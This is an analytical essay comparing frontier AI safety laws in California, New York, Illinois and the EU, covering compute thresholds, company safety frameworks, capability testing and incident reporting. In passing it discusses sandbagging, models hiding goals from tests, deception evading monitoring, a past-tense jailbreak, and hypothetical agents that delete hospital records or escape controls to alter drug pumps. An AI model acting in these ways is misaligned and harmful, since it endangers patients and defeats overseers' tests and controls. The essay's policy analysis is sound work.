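The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all rely mainly on plans that companies write. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, California requires both planning and action.

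The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that could pose a catastrophic risk), what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it responds to incidents, and how it manages risks from its own internal use of a model. Another topic is cybersecurity for unreleased model weights. The law lets the company decide what that security consists of, so a company that described a single password and then used it would arguably comply.

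The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same design. Pozza, Scott and White report that the governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and negotiated an amendment that the legislature passed in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text lists the same ten topics but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. An official can therefore argue more strongly against a vague framework in New York, but the added wording sets no minimum level of security.

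Illinois's SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But under the Act, the duties to have a framework and to hire an outside auditor every year start only on 1 January 2028. The ten topics use California's wording.

All three laws require developers to perform specific acts as well as write plans. For example, developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The laws largely omit a duty of care. In their opening findings, the California and New York legislatures say that safety will partly depend on "due care". But New York and Illinois leave duties under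 other laws in force, so ordinary lawsuits over carelessness remain possible.

The EU reaches a similar arrangement in two steps. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, points out that the Act words these duties broadly and gives no details on how to comply. The voluntary Code of Practice supplies those details. Companies that sign it commit to writing a safety framework. They also commit to outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. This goes further than California and New York, which only require a company to disclose how far it used outside evaluators.

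### Letting companies set their own examination

One argument for company-written plans is that developers know more about their models than legislators do. A developer can see what its unreleased model does and where its weights are, while a legislature writing detailed rules in 2025 would have been guessing about the models of 2027. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to follow rules they consider reasonable, that they tend to see their own rules that way, and that different companies can try different solutions. There is also a political argument, since CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the most ambitious proposal, SB 1047, in 2024.

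The objection is that a developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards are enough, so it can comply in full with a lax plan. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, make a related criticism of the EU's approach. They argue that giving providers wide discretion and industry a part in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). New York and Illinois also make it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework, which makes the framework enforceable but gives the developer a reason to promise little.

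Defenders can answer that companies have to publish their frameworks, so researchers can compare them and spot the weak ones. Self-interest also helps in some areas. A developer whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable trade secret, so it has good reason to write a strong security plan and follow it. That incentive is weaker for a safeguard that protects only people outside the company and delays a profitable release.

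Evidence from food safety supports the objection more than the defence. The US Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and in about half of the visits the product line the inspector had come to see was not running. Three years after the planning rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. These figures come from the system's first years and measure paperwork rather than illness, but they show that a plan achieves little when nobody can assess its design.

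Regulators could approve safety plans in advance more easily for frontier AI than for food or chemicals, because the new AI laws cover only a few companies. The federal workplace rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities. Coglianese and Lazer explain that advance approval costs too much when there are many sites and few officials, which appears to be why Canada approved fish processors' plans beforehand and the United States did not. A state could have experts read every frontier developer's framework before the company relied on it. California, New York and Illinois do not require this. To do so, each would have to hire people who can judge a framework's design, which the Department of Agriculture struggled to do.

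### Which developers the laws cover

The three states use the same two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue, to define which companies their laws cover. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

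Only large developers have to write a framework. A smaller frontier developer still has to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York originally defined large developers by computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test.

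EU rules have lower thresholds and no revenue test. CSIS puts the first threshold at 10^23 operations, above which a provider must document its model and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it. The EU's AI Office can extend these heavier duties to a smaller model by designating it.

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

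6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

The model is well above the EU's higher threshold but below the American one. If the developer then improves it with reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, using another 3.5 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.07 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model in all three states. The table adds two other invented models. One is a small model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens of the large model's answers, a technique called distillation. The other has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, so N in the formula is 50 billion.

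| Invented model | Operations | EU, 10^23 | EU, 10^25 | Three states, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, first training run | 7.2 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| Large model after reinforcement learning | 1.07 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Above |
| Small model trained on the large one's answers | 9 × 10^23 | Above | Below | Below |
| Trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion per token, 30 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |

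The duties of the large model's developer in the three states then depend on its revenue. If its revenue was $300 million last year, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, and doesn't need a framework. If its parent company had another $400 million in revenue, the combined $700 million makes it large. If it is independent and its revenue rises to $2 billion in 2027, it becomes large only in January 2028, because the laws use the previous year's revenue.

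### Who escapes

Few models have clearly crossed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three above it as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Because these are outside estimates and developers have since released newer models, the count gives only a rough idea of how many more models the lower threshold covers and does not establish who must comply today.

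The state laws don't cover small but capable models. Newsom made this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, which also used computation to decide which models it covered. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models whose computation cost at least $5 million, but New York's legislators dropped the clause. CSIS suggests they probably realised that developers could make small, powerful models without distillation.

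A rich company can also avoid the framework duty, however capable its model, because investment does not count as revenue. A start-up that raised $10 billion, sold nothing and trained a model with 10^27 operations would be a frontier developer but not a large one. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models.

Splitting the training between companies may be another way to avoid these duties. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model passes the threshold, but neither company passed it alone, so on a natural reading neither is a frontier developer. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, and a court there might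 decide otherwise.

Computation is still useful as a threshold because developers can calculate it before training starts, when they can't yet know what the model will be able to do. They therefore know in advance which duties will apply. The AGORA text of SB 53 shows that California's legislators wanted this early certainty. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether developers can apply them before training and whether outsiders can verify the result. Outsiders will find verification harder because they need the numbers of parameters and tokens, which companies often keep secret. The EU's power to designate smaller models deals more directly with Newsom's objection but gives developers less certainty.

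### Dividing duties along the supply chain

Harm can also arise after a model leaves its developer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four roles. In the hypothetical case of the hospital whose patient records a model deleted, the developer is the model provider, and a firm that trained the model further on medical text would be a fine-tuner. The firm that connected the model to the records system is an integrator, and the hospital, which uses the system, is a deployer. One company can hold several of these roles.

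Teichmann argues that duties should follow control and foresight, among other things. The developer chooses how to train the model and can foresee that, with access to a computer, it will sometimes take destructive steps. The integrator decides whether the software lets the model delete files, and the hospital decides whether a staff member must confirm each deletion.

The AI Act divides duties along similar lines. The model provider must give integrators information about the model's capabilities and limits. If the finished system counts as high-risk, the integrator must manage its risks and write instructions for using it. The hospital must follow those instructions, arrange human oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and stop using the system if it poses a risk. A fine-tuner can also become a provider, though it then documents only its own changes. Teichmann regards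 the point at which this happens as one of the Act's most significant grey areas. A start-up that adapts a model for medical use may therefore not know which duties it has taken on.

The integrator's and hospital's main duties depend on whether the system is classed as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas. An agent that tidies back-office records might not qualify. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

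The three state laws place no safety duties on the hospital or the integrator. The developer's framework would not have to cover the accident either, because the accident injured one patient and the framework deals only with catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

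Legislators can defend such a narrow scope because the developer is the only party that can change the model itself, a short list of duty-holders is easier to supervise, and hospitals are already subject to other laws. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve the problem of many hands, because agents widen the gaps between what the companies in the chain know. An integrator that has never seen the developer's test results has little reason to withhold permission to delete, and the developer does not know whether the hospital keeps backups.

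## Turning "make it safe" into required tests

A developer has to name the harm it wants to prevent before it can test whether a model is safe. A model that drafts letters safely might still help someone build a weapon, and no single test covers both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, finds that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A company has to make several choices to turn one of these harms into a required test, and if it is careless or reluctant, it can weaken the test at any of them.

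### From a harm to a threshold

For biological weapons, the harm is an attack that kills many people. The developer next needs a threat model, meaning a plausible route from the AI model to the harm. In one route, the model helps a novice with some scientific training who would normally give up when an experiment failed. In another, it helps an expert who wants to design something new. These routes need different tests. A quiz on textbook biology, for example, is weak evidence of whether a model can help a novice fix a failed experiment.

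The developer then chooses a measurable sign of the ability, since it can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. For its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured accuracy on a public set of biology questions and tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. It also ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices. Question sets take little effort to run and repeat, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models can often use shortcuts to find the right answer in multiple-choice tests. Uplift trials measure something closer to the actual harm but take far more work.

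A capability threshold sets how much of the ability is too much. In December 2025, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's was "meaningful" help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. A tester would need a number for either term, but OpenAI's date settles the baseline. Suppose novices complete 10% of a test procedure with the tools of 2021, 40% with last year's models and 45% with the new one. The new model adds 35 percentage points over OpenAI's baseline but only five over last year's models. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies judge a model by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing technology. By that standard, every release in a series could pass while the total help kept growing.

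The EU's Code of Practice requires measurable thresholds, including at least one that the model has not reached. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because methods for assessing risk are still developing, while xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely more on benchmark scores. Scores are easier to check, but a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation.

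### When to test and how hard to try

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Testers can give the model software tools, more attempts or extra training on the task. They also need a version without safeguards, because a refusal looks much like an inability to answer. OpenAI used such versions when it concluded that models like its deep research system were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

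Bengio and colleagues add that models in some experiments performed worse in tests than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging. They also report that the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, depend on the testers, their instructions and tools, and the number of rounds they get. A duty to "red-team the model" therefore sets no minimum effort unless the drafter specifies the testers' expertise, hours and access. Seven of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements* deal with drawing out a model's full abilities, and nine deal with when or how often to test.

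Developers typically test during training, before release and afterwards. A model may improve between tests, so some frameworks set a warning level below the real threshold. Anthropic once did this for the ability to do AI research. The company treated a model as below the threshold if it could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anyone with the tasks and the model could repeat that test.

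### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a response the company has fixed in advance. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that promises stronger security, limits on use and live monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use such weapons. A more exact version, with invented numbers, could be: if novices with the model complete at least 20 percentage points more of a test procedure than novices with the tools of 2021, the developer will not release it until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying, and failing, to get past its filters. Deciding this beforehand helps because the people who read the result will also know what a delay would cost, which could sway their judgment.

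The condition that triggers safeguards has to cover inconclusive test results. An unclear result requires no action if the condition is "if tests show that the model can help novices", but it requires safeguards if the condition is "unless tests rule out that the model can help novices". In 2025 several developers took the second, more cautious approach and strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model in two situations: when the model was far enough below the thresholds, or when it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were in place.

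The "then" can also be weak. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. At the highest risk level, Meta's framework required the company to stop development, whereas Nvidia's required a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, which could be the company's own AI ethics committee.

### Anthropic's "observe or expect"

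On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the threshold's wording led to this disclosure. Anthropic's policy offers two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years' worth of ordinary progress across models in one year. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will bring further acceleration.

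The filing based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The results depended on how the threshold was worded.

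| Trigger | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model can replace all research staff at competitive cost | Not met. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close. |
| Anthropic observes a doubling due to AI | Disputed. Anthropic did not base its finding on this. |
| Anthropic observes or expects a doubling due to AI | Met. |

The differences in the dispute over how much acceleration Anthropic had already observed are small. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most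 of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from the estimate that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, four days before the company announced it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with, among other things, the fastest extended progress the company had seen before AI contributed much. If that earlier pace was 10% faster than the average METR used, a factor of 2 shrinks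 to about 1.8.

The case for including "expect" is that benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the company has done the research that produced it, so any safeguard arrives late. But outsiders cannot check an expectation as they can check a score. Anthropic's filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In this case the company announced that it had met its own threshold, which was not the self-serving choice. But a company that wanted to stay below such a threshold could claim to expect less acceleration, and outsiders would not have the forecasts to contradict it.

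Anthropic could have kept a simple test of software tasks, but such tests become less informative as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Measuring the pace of progress addresses the actual worry more directly than any set of tasks does, but outsiders need the company's private data to calculate it.

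Meeting the threshold has so far changed less than the word "threshold" suggests. Zinner lists Anthropic's plans for this stage, which include recording critical development work, using AI to look for threats from insiders (human or AI), and assessing its models' alignment systematically. None requires Anthropic to pause training or hold back a model. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which introduced the third version of the policy, Anthropic explained that it had once hoped reaching a threshold would be an opportunity to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

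### Safety cases

When no single test can settle whether a model is safe, a developer can make a safety case. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer starts with the conclusion, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A critic can then challenge a specific claim or the step that links it to the conclusion.

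Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this structure. It makes eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". The report supports this second claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these models received and an assessment of their behaviour.

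Each of the four arguments supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they don't share a weakness. For instance, if the models could recognise when someone was testing them, the assessment of current models and the experience with earlier ones might both be misleading. The report lists this among its limitations.

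An if-then commitment fixes a developer's response before the result is known, while a safety case lets the developer weigh all the evidence afterwards. That makes a safety case better suited to abilities that no benchmark measures, but also easier to skew towards the conclusion the developer wants. An outside reader may still catch a weak safety case. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR responded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Bengio and colleagues point out that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

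### What 300 clean trials establish

Many safety cases rest on counts of failures, and a count of zero is easy to overrate. Suppose testers ask a model 300 times for help that it should refuse, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% when p is 1% and lower when p is higher. Statisticians would therefore say that the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence.

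The same reasoning gives a shortcut for any number of trials, n. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

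The true number of failures after 300 clean trials could be zero, but the test cannot exclude 10,000. Even one failure in the 300 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. In the invented obligation for the hospital's model, which allowed five destructive steps in 500 tasks, a model that barely passed could have a true rate of about 2.1%. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm. An office could tolerate 10,000 badly formatted letters, but one successful attack might be too many, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean trials.

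These figures hold only if the trials are independent. Thirty prompts repeated ten times each also make 300 trials, but if the wording of the prompt decides whether the model fails, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%. The test requests must also resemble those the model will receive. Testers learn little from a random sample of ordinary requests about how the model will respond to people who deliberately search for a weakness. Bengio and colleagues mention that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around some models' safety training.

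The testers must also recognise every failure and report every batch. Suppose a developer makes small changes to a model that fails 1% of the time, runs 20 batches of 300 trials and publishes only a clean one. Even if none of the changes made the model safer, the developer has about a 63% chance of getting at least one clean batch. A rule can prevent this by requiring the developer to register each test before running it. The model also has to behave in use as it does under test, and running more trials cannot guarantee that.

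### Government access before release

The executive order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary federal review of unreleased models gives the US government a chance to run its own tests. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the review lasts up to 30 days and covers the national security risks of the most advanced systems. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

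The White House said the purpose was to let developers share "cutting-edge cyber models" so that the government can protect critical infrastructure and improve its own defences. It also said it was not overseeing all new models. Early access can achieve that purpose even if nobody judges the model's safety, because a month's warning gives defenders time to fix weaknesses the model can find.

The order falls well short of a required test. A developer can decline to take part, and O'Brien's account mentions no result that would delay a release. The director of the National Security Agency leads the process of deciding which models qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary design but objected to the vague criteria. He thought they could let the government use the policy against companies it was fighting with, and gave the example of Anthropic,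 which was then in a legal dispute with the administration. A published threshold would answer part of that objection, since a company could then predict whether its model qualified.

Even a compulsory test would miss changes that happen after release. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which developers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that filters dangerous content.

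For some harms, a test before public release also comes too late. A model may speed up AI research inside the company months before any customer uses it, so some laws also require companies to disclose risks from internal use. An obligation can address both problems by specifying which events require a new test, such as the start of internal use, further training or access to a new tool.

### Can behaviour prove that something is absent?

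A model that hides a goal during testing produces the same test results as a model without that goal. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their argument on this point in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, because one success is enough. They can also show that bias, or errors in a defined task, stay within limits. But if a model may be acting differently because it is under test, no number of passed tests can establish that it has no hidden objective.

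Seth and Sankarapu compare 21 laws, standards and voluntary policies. For each, they ask what access to a model a checker would need to verify the safety claims, and what access independent checkers usually have. They find a mismatch in all seven cases they examine most closely. They acknowledge that part of this rests on judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. Their title also overstates what some laws demand. California's law requires a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, but not to prove that a model has no hidden goal. Still, developers make claims of this kind themselves, as Anthropic did when it called severe unknown misalignment very unlikely.

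One reply is that aviation and medicine also rely on tests and safety cases that give only probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a drug can fail, and that nothing comparable limits a frontier model. They would add evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple statistical tools that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is impressive in a laboratory, but the false alarms would be a problem at scale. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, a probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones.

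Another objection is that such probes would replace one fragile kind of evidence with another, since a probe may pick up a pattern unrelated to the danger. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They respond by requiring three kinds of evidence to agree: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set the pass marks, and the checker would publish the result whatever it was. They think parts of this are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

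The most practical response comes from research on AI control, which designs safeguards meant to limit harm even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu object that this does not address what some laws require. That is true, but a legislature can change the requirement. No current test can establish that a model has no hidden goals, but a law could instead require that a model be unable to delete backups without a person's approval. Testers can check this directly by instructing a model to try.

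### Turning the AI Act into automatic tests

Software companies often run automatic checks that block any new version that fails them. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) apply this idea to Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which contain the postponed duties for high-risk systems. They wrote 43 pass-or-fail checks and identified seven gaps where legal wording that suits older, predictive AI is hard to apply to systems that generate text.

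| Gap | Why the duty is hard to test | Example of what a check asks |
|---|---|---|
| Varying output (Article 10) | The same question can produce different answers. | Can the company reconstruct what the model received with each request? |
| Origin of training data (Articles 11 and 53) | A company that uses another firm's model never had the original data. | Has the model's provider published its summary of the data? |
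| Continuous compliance (Article 9) | Behaviour can change while the model's weights stay the same. | Have the documents the system consults changed since its last assessment? |
| Oversight at speed (Article 14) | An AI agent can act before a person can intervene. | Do irreversible actions wait for approval? |
| Open-ended robustness (Article 15) | "Appropriate levels" contains no number. | Does the system withstand enough attacks to meet a declared threshold? |
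| Emerging abilities (Article 9) | Nobody can list the risks of an ability that no one foresaw. | Has monthly probing found a new ability? |
| Fairness in text (Article 10) | Bias may lie in tone or emphasis. | Do answers differ when only the user's age, income, region or gender changes? |

For robustness, Paul and Nandy set the required pass rate at the higher of two figures, a minimum for the field and the provider's own documented rate minus a tolerated drop. If the minimum is 90% and the tolerated drop is three percentage points, a provider that documents that its system withstands 95% of attacks must reach 92%, while one that documents only 85% must reach 90%. Providers therefore gain by claiming less, and until an official standard exists, they also pick the benchmark behind the minimum. Paul and Nandy argue in defence that each number is recorded with its source, so an assessor can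 dispute it, whereas a vague promise would contain no number to dispute.

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two company systems. One was an advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day. Its owner rebuilt its document collection every week without reassessing the system, and over six weeks the share of fabricated answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The checks caught the first rebuild. They also found all eight problems that a manual audit had identified, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. Paul and Nandy don't report how many false alarms the checks raised, and two systems are too few to show that the results would hold elsewhere.

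Some of the numbers still depend on how a requirement is interpreted. Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's answers a day, which under the checks was far too few to detect "a 5% quality deviation" with 95% confidence. That could mean catching at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, which takes 59 answers, or estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, which takes about 385. Paul and Nandy do not give the number their check required.

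The other system wrote marketing copy, and the checks matched all four of the manual audit's findings. Paul and Nandy classify it as a limited-risk system, yet three of the four findings cite articles that apply only to high-risk systems. Those three weaknesses are real, but they do not breach the cited articles if the system is limited-risk. The software takes the legal classification as given, so a person has to get it right before the checks run.

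## Reporting to the public and to authorities

A developer's test results stay inside the company unless it is obliged to share them with people who can use them. Customers and researchers want to know what a new model can do and what risks its developer found. Regulators need details that would help thieves or competitors if they were published. Police and emergency planners need to hear within hours that something has gone wrong, even before the cause is known. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all combine public reports, confidential reports and urgent notices, but differ in what each of these contains.

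### Public and confidential reports

California requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card, which developers already tend to publish with a new model. New York's amended Act has much the same requirements.

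A developer may remove passages from the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California then requires the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but only an official who obtains the full version can judge whether the developer had a good reason to remove it.

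Both states also require large developers to submit confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California, developers submit these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the state.

The Code of Practice gives the regulator more information, and the public less, than California's rules do. Its main document is the model report, which the developer sends to the EU's AI Office. In it, the developer describes the model and how it behaves, explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, documents how it found and reduced risks, and attaches reports from outside evaluators. This gives the AI Office a complete argument that it can challenge. The public receives a summary at most, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risks. Researchers can be more certain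 of seeing something under California's rules.

Incident reports are shorter. Both states ask for the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short, plain description, which a company can write in an hour. Reports under the Code contain more, including the chain of events and the root cause. After its initial report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

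### What counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

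All but the last category in California's definition of a critical safety incident require harm to have happened already. If a thief copies the weights of a frontier model but has not yet hurt anyone, the theft does not count. New York's amended definition closely follows California's. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 was wider and also covered stolen weights and critical failures of controls, when either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

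The Code builds on the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, so the theft of a model's weights counts as a serious incident in Europe even if nobody is hurt.

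CSIS contrasts New York's single deadline of 72 hours with the graded deadlines of California and the Code.

| Regime | What counts | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Four kinds of event, three of which require harm | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority |
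| New York | Much the same | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm, disruption or cybersecurity breach | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### One incident on every clock

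Suppose New York's law has just taken effect and a developer sells the same frontier model in both states and in the EU, where it has signed the Code. At 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, one of its engineers finds that an AI agent running on the model has escaped its controls, broken into a hospital's network and changed the settings on the drug pumps, injuring one patient. The agent is still active, and the engineer can see at once that the model caused the harm.

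| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 5 January, 09:00 | California's 24-hour notice, because more patients are in danger |
| Wednesday 6 January | The Code's two-day report, if the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital |
| Thursday 7 January, 09:00 | New York's report |
| Saturday 9 January | The Code's five-day report on a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Thursday 14 January | The Code's ten-day report, if the patient has died |
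| Tuesday 19 January | California's ordinary report, and the Code's 15-day report on serious harm to health |

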